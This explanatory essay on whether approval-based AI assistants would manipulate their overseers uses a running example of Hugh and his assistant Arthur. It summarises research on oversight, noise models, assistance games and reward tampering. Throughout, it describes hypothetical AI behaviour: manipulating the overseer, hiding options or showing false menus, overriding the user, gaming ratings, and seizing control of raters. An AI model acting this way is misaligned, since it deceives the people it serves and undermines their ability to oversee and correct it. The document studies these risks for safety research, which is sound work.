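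Another way to help Hugh is to show him less at a time. *Universality and security amplification*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, considers a group of overseers who break each question into pieces. Suppose no input below a certain complexity can mislead an individual. If the group splits every more complex input into pieces below that threshold, the simplest input that misleads the group must be more complex than the simplest one that misleads a single member. Building groups out of groups would raise the threshold further, until no feasible attack remained. The argument depends on the simplest pieces being safe and on the group behaving well whenever each member does. Both are uncertain, because a very short message can alarm Hugh, and ten people who each check one clause of a mortgage may all miss a trap created by two clauses together.

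Christiano also saw a defence in his earlier idea of choosing Arthur's internal steps by approval. Hugh would not approve of a step that searches for ways to fool him, so Arthur would not take it. This would help against deliberate deception but less against accidentally misleading proposals, because each step towards them may look harmless. Christiano hoped the checking could stop at routines weaker than Hugh, which would be less able to exploit him. He thought the biggest open question was whether approval could govern an AI's internal workings. He did not think the overall problem ruled out the approach, but said he would be more comfortable with systems that didn't use their ingenuity to exploit their users.

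### An argument that nobody can check

These helpers are useful only if they can recognise a mistake, and Dai objected that in philosophy they may not be able to. Suppose someone tells an AI to talk with Christiano, for years if necessary, until he accepts a particular moral theory. The conversation would look like an ordinary discussion of ethics. If it led him to a false conclusion, neither he nor his own AI could find the error unless somebody had worked out which kinds of philosophical reasoning reliably lead to the truth.

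Hugh could face the same problem if he asked Arthur how much of his income he should give away. He can check a claim about bond fees against the contract, but he can't look up whether an argument about his duties to strangers is sound.

Christiano replied that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. If an attacker can predict that a message will lead Christiano astray, an equally capable defender can predict it too. He supported this with a simple model in which X is the judgement Hugh would reach after ideal deliberation and X′ is the judgement he actually reaches. A protective AI sees X′ and forms its own best guess about X. If the AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker cannot push that guess in a predictable direction, because the AI will already have allowed for any effect the attacker could predict.

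Suppose Hugh thought he should give away 10% of his income, but after a long conversation he says 40%. If his AI knows that this conversation would bring almost anyone to 40%, whether or not 40% is right, the AI learns nothing from his new answer. It can keep treating his original 10% as the best evidence of what he would conclude after ideal deliberation.

A sound argument also convinces almost everyone, so the AI may be able to tell that the conversation is persuasive but not whether it persuades people because it is correct. Christiano conceded that a defender might be unable to tell the difference when the right answer depends on things that only other people know. He also noted that nobody has defined ideal deliberation, and that an AI which defers to Hugh does more than treat his opinions as evidence.

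Dai considered a filter that flags anything an uncompromised person would be unlikely to say, but worried that it would also flag honest changes of mind, which are sometimes surprising. If people's AIs treated every surprising opinion as a sign of an attack, moral progress would depend on which opinions the filters could predict. Christiano preferred to postpone the hardest moral questions until after the period of rapid AI development, and to tell AIs in the meantime not to treat untrusted conversations as evidence about what is good. He worried that people would keep arguing online anyway, without asking their AIs for protection.

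### How well people judge with AI help

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether people can judge AI answers on subjects they know little about. They recruited 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, and each had two possible answers. Participants first gave their own estimate, then read an answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model that they knew was usually but not always right. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its answer.

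The lists did not help. Participants who had them got 73% of the questions right, and those who didn't got 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done slightly better by accepting every answer it gave.

The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so the research helped somewhat. But many participants treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the answer. Experts thought only 39% of the lines of research GPT-4 suggested for the questions it got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply to simple forms of help and provide little evidence about more elaborate ones.

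Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had more success with a different division of labour in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They built an AI that checks facts with a search engine and had it assess 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the combined verdict of several raters was more accurate than the AI's.

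The researchers then gave raters different kinds of help with those difficult sentences. Showing them only search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped them when the AI was right but hurt them when it was wrong, with no clear gain overall. Showing them a case for each verdict avoided this excessive trust in the AI but did not improve their accuracy either. When the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and raters with quotations judged the rest, the combined accuracy was 91.3%.

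Once raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped them significantly, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The division of labour also relies on the AI being unsure when it is wrong. If Arthur picks a proposal from thousands because it scores so well, an AI rater may be confidently wrong about it, and then no human would see it.

Debate between AIs has had mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after either a debate between AIs or a conversation with a single AI adviser. Among those who started with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a conversation with the adviser. Recchia and colleagues note that earlier studies often compared debate with an adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the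 time. They knew of no published test in which human judges did better with a method like debate than with a leading model that gave its best answer.

People judging a debate can also be swayed by how cleverly a side presents its case. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In each debate, one side accused the true culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a slanted style of presentation. The slant moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Only 30% of participants could say which side had used it. The side that spoke first also had a large advantage. People named the true culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing him spoke first, and 41% when it spoke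 second.

The effect size is probably not typical, because Liu and colleagues kept only slanted debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. Such selection still matters for Hugh, because an Arthur trained to win debates would also keep whatever worked on the judge.

### Overseers who tire

Participants in these studies judged a limited number of cases and usually earned more for being right, whereas Hugh might face a stream of requests every day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws on decades of automation research, argues that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities it requires. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention and lose skills they no longer practise. They are then least prepared for the rare case when they need to step in.

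Mitchell and colleagues warn that training could make this worse. Hugh might approve a plan when he is tired because its summary reads smoothly. If developers count his approval as a success and train on it, Arthur learns to write smoother summaries, even if nobody intends this, and Hugh becomes more likely to approve the next plan without thinking. The paper presents this loop as a risk but does not test it experimentally.

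Mitchell and colleagues suggest having Hugh record his own view before he sees Arthur's, and giving him regular breaks. Supervisors could also watch for signs that he has stopped checking, such as shorter reviews with an unchanged approval rate, and plant known errors among the proposals. If Hugh usually catches 18 out of 20 and this month catches nine, his recent approvals deserve less weight. Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without doing the job well. Planted errors also test only for mistakes somebody has thought of, while a wide search can find others.

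### Auditing with deliberately impaired ratings

Nobody knows what Hugh would think if he made no mistakes, so designers can't directly measure how far his considered ratings depart from that. One commenter in a discussion of Christiano's ideas suggested measuring a similar but observable gap. Hugh would rate proposals very quickly, or while drunk, and Arthur would act on those ratings. Later, with time to think or once sober, Hugh would judge whether the results were acceptable. In another version, Hugh would learn a friend's preferences in a five-minute conversation using only gestures, enter them as best he could, and ask the friend to judge what Arthur did. Engineers could also distort ratings in software, which would let them try many kinds of error with little effort.

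If Arthur still avoids seriously harmful actions when he has only the impaired ratings, that is some evidence that he can tolerate errors in ordinary ratings. The audit has to examine the proposals Arthur chooses, because hurried and considered ratings may agree closely on a random sample but differ greatly on those proposals. Repeating the test with progressively wider searches would also be useful. In the table, the average gap between rating and worth is close to zero for 10 proposals and 0.63 for 10,000, so a test with a narrow search would have missed the problem.

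The audit shows how Arthur copes when Hugh is rushed or drunk, but Hugh's worst errors may have other causes. When Hugh is sober and has a free afternoon, he can catch a fee he missed while rushing. But if Arthur has given him a bad argument about how much he owes to strangers, Hugh may find it just as convincing the second time, and the audit would then record that his two ratings agree.

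## Can the human's answers be treated as noisy signs of a hidden true approval?

Arthur could treat Hugh's answers as evidence of a hidden true approval instead of trying to maximise them. On this proposal, an action's true approval is the rating Hugh would give it if he were free of error and manipulation. Nobody can observe it directly, but Hugh's actual answers indicate it, much as a bathroom scale indicates a person's weight. Manipulating Hugh would be like leaning on the scale, which changes the reading but not the weight. It would change his answers but not the true approval, so Arthur would have no reason to do it.

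Let *f*(*a*) be the true approval of an action *a*, let *y* be the answer Hugh gives, and let *s* be his state when he gives it, such as rested, drunk or manipulated. The noise model is P(*y* | *f*(*a*), *s*), the probability of each answer given the true approval and Hugh's state. Arthur starts with some beliefs about *f*, and each answer changes them by Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

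P(*f* | *y*, *s*) ∝ P(*y* | *f*(*a*), *s*) × P(*f*)

Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected *f*. An assistant that maximised the expected answer *y* could raise it by changing *s*. But if a manipulated Hugh approves of everything, P(*y* | *f*(*a*), *s*) is the same for every possible *f*, so his answer doesn't change Arthur's beliefs about *f*. Approval is weaker evidence about *f* when a manipulation produces it more reliably. Christiano's protective AI reasoned this way when it ignored a conversation that would lead almost anyone to give away 40% of their income.

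Everitt and Hutter give an example in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018), a report that their 2019 paper on reward tampering replaced. A robot can make paper clips more easily than pencils, so it asks its supervisor a leading question that almost anyone would answer with "paperclips". A simple learner counts the reply as a preference for paper clips, but a more intelligent one does not.

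### What an honest answer is worth

Suppose Arthur has found a new pension fund, and there is a 0.3 probability that switching to it would be good for Hugh. Switching is worth +1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and leaving the pension alone is worth 0. If Arthur couldn't ask Hugh, he would leave it alone, because switching has an expected value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

In his normal state, Hugh approves of good actions 90% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time. He therefore approves of the switch with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. If he does, the probability that the switch is good rises to 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. If Arthur asks honestly and switches only when Hugh approves, he gains 0.27 on average from good switches and loses 0.07 from bad ones, for a net gain of 0.20.

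Arthur could instead manipulate Hugh, who would then approve 99% of the time whether the switch was good or bad. Approval would leave the probability at 0.3, so Arthur would leave the pension alone whatever Hugh said, and get 0. By manipulating Hugh, Arthur would lose information worth 0.20. He would even give up as much as 0.20 to stop somebody else from manipulating Hugh.

Arthur may not know whether Hugh has been manipulated, perhaps because a salesman phoned that morning. If he puts the chance above about 34%, Hugh's approval no longer makes the switch more likely to be good than bad, so Arthur ignores it. This protects Hugh from the salesman, but it also means that Arthur will overrule a clear-headed Hugh if Arthur is suspicious enough.

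All of this assumes that Arthur's noise model is correct. The table compares him with two assistants whose models are wrong.

| What Arthur assumes about a manipulated Hugh | Expected from asking honestly | Expected from manipulating | Actual result of manipulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| He approves 99% of the time, so approval means nothing | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| He answers as he normally would | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
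| He approves 99% of the time, and approval means what it normally does | 0.20 | 0.58 | −0.40 |

The second assistant thinks manipulation has no effect, so it has no reason either to manipulate Hugh or to refrain. It might use a manipulative message just because that message is shorter. It would then take his approval at face value and switch the pension 99% of the time, at an average loss of about 0.40.

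The third assistant foresees that manipulation will produce approval, but still thinks each approval makes the switch 79% likely to be good. An approved switch would then be worth 0.79 − 0.21, or about 0.59, and it expects one 99% of the time. It manipulates Hugh because it expects to gain 0.58 by doing so, but it also loses about 0.40.

### The dispute over value learning

Armstrong and Christiano disagreed online about whether value learning, in which an AI infers what people want from what they say and do, invites manipulation. Armstrong imagined an AI that isn't sure whether a customer wants home delivery. The AI can ask, but if its designers have defined wanting home delivery as saying "home delivery" when asked, it will force the customer to say it if it can.

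Christiano thought this was a strange way to set up the problem. The usual approach specifies how a person's words depend on their preferences, and then lets the AI infer the preferences from the words. In such a model the preferences are fixed before the AI first acts, so the AI can alter the evidence about them but not the preferences themselves.

Christiano argued that even a bad model would not cause manipulation. He supposed that the designers wrongly assume people are perfectly reliable, and that the AI could easily make someone say they like death. If the AI doesn't recognise its effect on what the person says, it has no reason to use that effect, and if it does, it won't treat the words as evidence. Christiano could find no case in between and could not construct a Bayesian agent that behaved as Armstrong feared. He allowed for exceptions if the designers dictate how the AI must react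 to each answer instead of giving it a model, or if they use a model in which the person's preferences depend on the AI's actions.

In the pension example, Christiano's two cases are the second and first rows of the table. The third row is the case in between. Its assistant is not a consistent Bayesian, because it forecasts Hugh's answers with one model and interprets them with another. A consistent Bayesian can never expect evidence to move its beliefs in a particular direction. Before Arthur asks honestly, his expected later belief is 0.34 × 0.79 + 0.66 × 0.05, which is the 0.30 he started with. The third assistant expects its belief to be 0.79 after it manipulates Hugh.

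Engineers could easily build the third assistant by accident. Everitt and Hutter consider agents in which one component plans and another, the reward predictor, learns from human data what to value. They show that a naive reward predictor can give the planner a reason to corrupt the data. They also prove that an agent that uses a single set of beliefs for both planning and learning what to value has no direct incentive to corrupt the data, meaning that it never prefers a plan because the plan would mislead its own learning. They consider the drawback of this design mainly practical, since separate components are convenient for engineers and full Bayesian reasoning often requires too much computation.

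Everitt and Hutter describe a test for systems that stay in two parts. The planner forecasts what the reward predictor will believe after each plan, and may use a plan only if the average forecast equals the predictor's current belief. This blocks the third assistant, whose belief would rise from 0.30 to 0.79. But the test can be too strict. If the planner already knows what the predictor is about to learn, even an honest question fails, and sometimes no plan passes.

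Armstrong argued that balanced expectations are not enough, using another researcher's example of an AI that forces a person to answer at random. Suppose Arthur makes Hugh spin a wheel that comes up "yes" 30% of the time, and treats the result as settling whether the pension switch is good. Arthur's belief becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so its average is still 0.30 and the plan passes the test. He expects to gain 0.30 from the plan, compared with 0.20 from an honest answer that leaves him unsure. But the wheel carries no information about the pension, and he loses 0.12 on average. The test checks whether Arthur expects his belief to be pushed in one direction, but not whether the answer depends on *f*.

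Armstrong also objected that a consistent Bayesian with the wrong model can behave much like a manipulator. If someone at gunpoint reports being maximally happy, an AI with a sensible model would conclude that they are lying, but one that assumes people are perfectly rational would conclude that they enjoy being threatened. Suppose Arthur makes that assumption and knows that tenants who fear for their rent type 1.0 into every box. He already believes that threatened tenants are content, so he expects to learn nothing from Hugh's answer and threatens him only because he thinks Hugh will like it.

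*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), which Armstrong wrote with Sören Mindermann, describes this ambiguity formally. An AI can override a person, through propaganda, drugs or even brain surgery, so that the person acts to maximise a new reward function. An observer can conclude either that the person is still rational and now wants what the new function rewards, or that the person's wants have not changed and the AI has taken over their behaviour. Both conclusions fit the person's behaviour, but only the second counts the override as a harm.

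Christiano was right that a consistent assistant gains no evidence by manipulating Hugh if it treats *f* as fixed. But Armstrong's examples show that this result requires a single model that both forecasts and interprets the answers, and that can identify which answers were coerced. Armstrong added that most proposals for value learning, probably including those based on approval, let the AI's actions affect the values it is supposed to learn. Christiano agreed in part, conceding that it is very hard to specify how people's words and actions relate to their preferences. This difficulty also makes it uncertain whether Arthur can learn *f* at all.

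### Assistance games

Researchers study this proposal most directly in assistance games, in which a human and an AI assistant share a reward function that only the human knows. The assistant has to learn it from what the human does. The best-known version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. It builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Because the assistant receives the same reward as the human, it does not gain from approval itself.

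*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recasts the assistance game as a signalling game, in which the human's choices are messages to the robot. The human takes part because she expects the robot to recommend something better than she could find herself. Her rationality is limited, so she uses a noisy version of her own utility to decide whether to switch the robot off.

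Early work on assistance games assumed that both players can see everything relevant. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* and asked whether an assistant that shares the human's goals would ever have a reason to restrict what the human sees. An action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward but leave the human better informed. One observation is less informative than another if someone could produce it by deleting or scrambling parts of the other.

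Emmons and colleagues' first example favours the proposal. An assistant is installing software on a remote machine that keeps no log, and the installation succeeds half the time. Afterwards the human can run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software is there and −2 if it is not, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the human does nothing. If the assistant switches the log on, the human runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its own failures. They contrast this with training on human feedback, where earlier work found that an assistant can have a reason to hide error messages because hiding them earns better ratings.

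### Reasons to interfere that have nothing to do with approval

Emmons and colleagues then found three reasons why an assistant with the right goal might still interfere.

An assistant may interfere with what a person sees in order to pass on something it knows. In one example, a person asks for a list of the ten versions of a software package. Only some are available, and only some of those work with the person's other software. The assistant knows which ones work but cannot send a message, so it deletes the others from the list. The person picks from what remains without suspecting anything and gets a version that works. In every optimal solution to this game, the assistant hides entries.

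Whether this counts as withholding information depends on what the person knows. Someone who knows the assistant's rule learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, because the shortened list shows which versions will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that if they judge interference by the assistant's whole policy instead of by single actions, some optimal solution always avoids it. They also prove that a person who knows the policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, which is why they call it interference rather than deception. Hugh has never read Arthur's policy, so he would not have this protection.

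The assistant may also interfere to find out what the human wants. Suppose a person is choosing between two computers, both built for ordinary processing, that differ slightly. The assistant must later choose for them between an ordinary computer and one built for graphics, and it doesn't know which they prefer. So it makes one of the two machines look like a graphics machine and watches which they pick.

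Arthur could do the same to Hugh. Suppose Hugh is choosing between two savings accounts whose interest differs by £5, and next month Arthur must put £10,000 of Hugh's money into either a savings account or a bond. If Arthur labels one of the accounts as a bond, he risks £5 of Hugh's money to learn something about Hugh's preferences that may be worth hundreds. He lies to Hugh even though he isn't seeking approval and wants to learn *f* accurately in order to serve it. Maximising expected *f* makes information about *f* valuable, and Arthur can sometimes get that information with little loss by watching how a person reacts to a false menu they believe is real.

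The third reason comes from the noise model. Emmons and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, a common model of imperfect choice in which people are more likely to choose better options. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(*βv*), where *v* is its value and *β* measures how reliably the person chooses. With two options whose values differ by *d*, the person picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*βd*)). If *β* is 1, this probability is 73% when the values differ by 1 and 98% when they differ by 4. If *β* is close to 0, the person chooses almost at random.

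In their example, a person must run a command with one of two settings. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that says only which setting is better. With the summary, the person sees a choice between 0 and an average of 4. If *β* is 1, they choose the better setting 98% of the time and receive 3.93 on average. With the manual, they choose it 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and almost always when it is worth 7, for an average of 3.86. The assistant therefore does slightly better by withholding the manual, even though neither of them has information the other couldn't get.

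The result depends on *β*. If *β* is 0.5 instead, the same calculation gives 3.71 for the manual and 3.52 for the summary. An assistant that overestimated how reliably the person chooses would calculate that withholding the manual helps, and would leave the person worse off by doing so. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every value of *β* there is some game in which the best assistant interferes, but the game has to be chosen for that value.

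The Boltzmann model also leaves out the state *s*. It treats errors as honest mistakes and explains every answer by how much the person values each option, so it cannot describe a Hugh whose judgement has been bypassed. If manipulation makes Hugh approve of something 99% of the time, an assistant that uses this model and assumes *β* is 1 will wrongly infer a strong preference, concluding that he values it 4.6 points more than the alternative.

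### When the reasons disappear

Emmons and colleagues prove that the first two reasons can disappear if the human responds optimally. If the assistant has no private information, or can tell the human everything it knows without penalty, there is an optimal solution in which it never interferes. In the software example, it would tell the human which versions work. If the human can also send messages to the assistant without penalty, there is an optimal solution in which the assistant never interferes and the human takes what they see at face value and chooses what they like best.

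Letting the assistant send messages freely is not enough to stop it from testing the human. In the example with the two computers, the assistant learns nothing unless the human can reply. The human could reply through the choice itself, for instance by agreeing beforehand that picking the first computer means "I prefer graphics machines". Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, because people would have to give up the computer they want to send a signal.

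They also doubt that real communication is ever free, because messages take time to read and the human and the assistant may misunderstand each other. The proofs assume an optimal human, but the manual example shows that a Boltzmann human can give the assistant a reason to interfere even when neither has private information.

They tested how these incentives trade off in a simulated game with five products. Each product has two attributes, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the product's value is the sum of the two. The human sees the first attribute of every product, and the assistant sees the second attribute of some of them. The assistant can hide products. The human then chooses among the rest by the Boltzmann rule, using only the first attribute. They ran 30,000 trials for each setting.

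When the assistant had no private information, every additional product it hid made the result worse. The more it knew, the more products it paid to hide. In another test the assistant saw the second attribute of two products, and the researchers varied how reliably the human chose. For the two extreme kinds of human, the rules of the game give these average payoffs:

| Products hidden | Human who chooses at random | Human who always picks the best visible attribute |
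|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

If the human chooses at random, the assistant should hide four products, which amounts to making the choice for them. If the human reads the visible attribute perfectly, the assistant should hide only one, because hiding more destroys information that only the human has. The simulation showed the same pattern. Hiding as much as possible was best at the lowest value of *β*, 0.01, while at higher values the assistant had to balance the information it revealed against the information it destroyed.

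No real people took part, and Emmons and colleagues leave tests with people and with other models of human error to later work. The pattern is still a worry for Hugh, because the lower Arthur rates Hugh's judgement, the more reason Arthur has to make Hugh's choices for him. If Arthur underestimates Hugh, Arthur will take over too much. Emmons and colleagues suggest that designers could make assistants disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

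Some of this interference is harmless. Removing software that won't work from a list doesn't bypass anyone's judgement, and most people would be grateful for it. But presenting a false menu to study someone's reaction misrepresents the facts to them, even if they benefit later. An assistant that uses a noise model doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it counts only how well things turn out.

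### A distorted answer that Arthur can decode

Manipulated answers can still be good evidence. If manipulation distorts them in a predictable way, Arthur can reverse the distortion and learn as much as before. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) uses this point in an example where a CIRL system chooses to manipulate its operator.

The operator has one of three wishes, numbered 0, 1 and 2, with equal probability. The system first decides whether to manipulate the operator, then hears a request, then carries out action 0, 1 or 2. Action 0 shuts the system down. For Hugh, the wishes might be that Arthur switches himself off, buys one fund, or buys another. Hugh states his wish accurately unless Arthur manipulates him. Manipulation moves his answer up by one place, so 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2, and 2 becomes 0. Arthur can undo this by moving the answer back, but he is not certain how manipulation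 affects Hugh, and it might move the answer by two places instead.

In Carey's payoff formula, shutting down is worth 0. If the system stays on, the result is worth 1 when the action matches the wish and −1 when it doesn't, plus 1 if the system manipulated the operator. The extra point belongs to the operator's own utility. In Hugh's case, the manipulation might also get him to cancel subscriptions he never uses. The formula gives these average payoffs:

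| What Arthur does | If he is right about the distortion | If he is wrong about it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves Hugh alone and does as he asks | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Manipulates Hugh and reverses the distortion he expects | 1.33 | 0 |

If Arthur gives probability *p* to one kind of distortion, manipulating Hugh and reversing that distortion is worth 1.33*p*, which is more than 0.67 whenever *p* is above one half. He therefore manipulates Hugh and bets on the more likely distortion, unless he thinks the two are equally likely. For example, if he is 60% sure, he expects 0.80.

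Carey and Everitt's description of the example doesn't quite fit these payoffs. They say a wrong bet yields −2/3, which is worse than shutting down, but the formula gives 0. The payoff would be −2/3 if manipulation brought no extra point. They also say the second kind of operator answers truthfully even after manipulation, but their rule for decoding the answers fits an operator whose answers move by two places. The incentive to manipulate is the same under either description.

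In this example, Arthur manipulates Hugh because he estimates that doing so serves Hugh better and loses no information, not because it wins approval or makes Hugh easier to please. Without the extra point, he would have no reason to manipulate Hugh. But if he were certain how the distortion worked, he would also have no reason to avoid manipulating him, because he could decode the answer perfectly.

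Leaving Hugh alone and doing as he asks gives 0.67 however manipulation would have affected him, so this value does not depend on Arthur's model of manipulation. An assistant that maximises expected *f* gives no special weight to this kind of safety, because it only compares averages, and their accuracy depends on the accuracy of its beliefs.

Carey and Everitt identify conditions under which a CIRL system shuts down whenever it should. The system must know the operator's values, know what the operator has seen and be able to control whether it shuts down, and the operator must never ask it to shut down needlessly. They add that these conditions hold only in restricted circumstances. Earlier work they cite found that CIRL systems may ignore instructions when the person giving them is not fully rational or when the system starts with inaccurate beliefs. A suspicious Arthur could likewise overrule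 a clear-headed Hugh.

Even a system that shuts down at the right times can manipulate people. In another of their examples, a chatbot manipulates a user into giving the wrong instruction about whether to shut down, then does the opposite, so it shuts down exactly when the user would really want it to. But if the user's wishes change and they just want the chatbot to obey, it scores −1, while shutting down would have scored 0. A chatbot that follows the instruction without manipulating the user would satisfy this wish as well.

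Designers might reply that a good estimate of *f* would include Hugh's dislike of being manipulated. In the example with three wishes, manipulation gains at most 0.67 on average, so Arthur would stop if Hugh's dislike outweighed that gain. But Arthur has to learn the strength of that dislike from Hugh's answers, which he interprets with the same noise model he uses to decide whether manipulation is worthwhile.

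## Can true approval be learned where people answer wrongly?

Whether Arthur can learn Hugh's true approval from his answers depends on how the answers go wrong. Random errors cancel out as Arthur collects more answers, but systematic errors remain because they push the answers in the same direction every time.

Suppose the true approval of a five-year bond is 0.3. Hugh rates it 0.2 too high on cheerful days and 0.2 too low on gloomy ones, and the two are equally common. Arthur averages many independent ratings. Now suppose Hugh also always overlooks the early-withdrawal penalty, which adds 0.4 to each rating.

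| Ratings averaged | Typical error from moods alone | Typical error with the overlooked penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.40 |

With the overlooked penalty, the bond's average rating settles at 0.7. If a savings account has a true approval of 0.5 and Hugh rates it correctly on average, the error favours the bond, so Arthur buys the bond, and each new rating makes him surer that he is right.

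The Boltzmann model from the last section treats every mistake as random, so its conclusions can be badly wrong when someone repeats a mistake. Suppose Hugh wants to cancel his gym membership but forgets every month. With *β* set to 1, the model predicts that someone who values cancelling 1 point more than keeping the membership would still keep it in 27% of months, and someone with the opposite preference would do so in 73%. The evidence therefore favours the opposite preference by 2.7 to 1 after one month and by about 163,000 to 1 after twelve.

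Arthur cannot correct such errors just by knowing that they exist. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* gives the example of anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To correct for it, Arthur would need to know how large the effect is for each kind of purchase, and ideally how large it is for Hugh.

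### "What Hugh will say"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that human raters' errors are regular enough to predict, so the best explanation of their answers is one that also predicts the errors. Arthur could read the ratings file as a record of how good each plan is for Hugh, or of what Hugh will say about each plan. These readings differ only where Hugh is wrong, and there the evidence favours the second.

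Suppose Hugh has marked 1,000 plans as good or bad, and marked ten of them wrongly because he overlooked penalties. An Arthur who assumes the file records which plans are good must treat the ten as random errors, at a rate of 1%. An Arthur who predicts what Hugh will say, including where he overlooks penalties, predicts all 1,000 marks correctly. The marks in the file are about 10²⁴ times more probable under the second assumption, a difference of 81 bits.

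A preference for simple explanations could still favour the first reading if describing Hugh's blind spot took more than 81 extra bits. That is only about ten characters of text, and a full account of human psychology would be far longer. But this advantage doesn't last, because every further 1,000 plans with the same error rate raises the threshold by another 81 bits, while the description of the blind spot stays the same length. An assistant that already has a detailed model of Hugh, because it talks to him every day, needs hardly any extra description.

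Demski arrived at this problem in *Stable Pointers to Value II* by trying to repair a simpler design. Suppose trainers teach a system to recognise bridge-building from camera images. It can then satisfy its own classifier by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. The trainers can add negative examples that show a television in front of the lens, but they can't foresee every trick, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning while the classifier stays fixed.

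A better design applies the classifier to the system's model of the world. The classifier then rejects the video for the right reason, because the model contains a television and no bridge. If the system later revises its model of physics, the trainers can refit the classifier on the original examples. But, as discussed earlier, adding examples cannot rule out the literal reading, that "building a bridge" means whatever people labelled that way in the training set.

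The same goes for Hugh's ratings. If he discovers that he overrated a bond and changes 0.9 to 0.3, the corrected entry fits both "how good it is" and "whatever Hugh finally entered". One reader of Demski's essay found it frustrating that a system with a good model of the world could still misread what people were pointing at. Demski also felt there should be some way to tell the system about its mistake, but thought this seemed to require a different kind of feedback.

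*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about Yudkowsky's argument, asks whether the difference matters. One participant doesn't see why a standard that is slightly off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. The other replies that a small error everywhere would be fine, but human ratings are close to what people want in some situations and wildly wrong in others. Even everyday ratings can be far off. Queues may take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only 30% of someone's memory of it, so an assistant that maximised Hugh's rating the next morning would have little reason to shorten them.

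The doubtful participant suggested that a trillion varied examples might define a concept such as happiness well enough. The other agreed that the system would probably form a concept of happiness much like ours, but expected training to make it pursue the ratings instead, because doing so brings more reward whenever ratings and happiness differ. Penalizing attempts to seize control of the raters may not help. In a simulated test, a system that can predict how it will be rated does not lock the simulated raters into suits that press the approval button, because the real raters are watching and would object. Outside the test, it can put the real raters in the suits. It can do this without a long-term plan, as long as it accurately models where the ratings come from.

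The doubtful participant still thought a system might learn simple aversions, such as an aversion to hurting people, before it knew much about raters. Those aversions would have to generalise far enough to cover new ways of hurting people, but not so far that they became a theory of what raters dislike.

### Learning from mistakes that people later noticed

Armstrong considered a similar generalisation problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. A cleaning robot rushes about and breaks a white vase, so its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one. Each rule is a patch, and a robot that still gains by rushing will tend to choose the nearest behaviour that no patch covers. Armstrong suggested that the system learn what the patches have in common. From rules against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat and obeying drunk people, it might work out that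 it should not imprison small children. Armstrong also asked whether a system could learn this way without simply learning to manipulate people.

One commenter was hopeful, because neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this works only when the unwanted rule is the more complicated one. If people press a button to give rewards, the simplest rule that fits will often be that reward comes from the button. Armstrong later wrote that he no longer really agreed with the essay.

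In a separate exchange, Armstrong proposed labelling some actions as illegitimate ways of raising approval and letting the AI generalise from them. A critic replied that the AI would by default learn to treat an action as legitimate if a human would label it legitimate, and that this label is another kind of approval.

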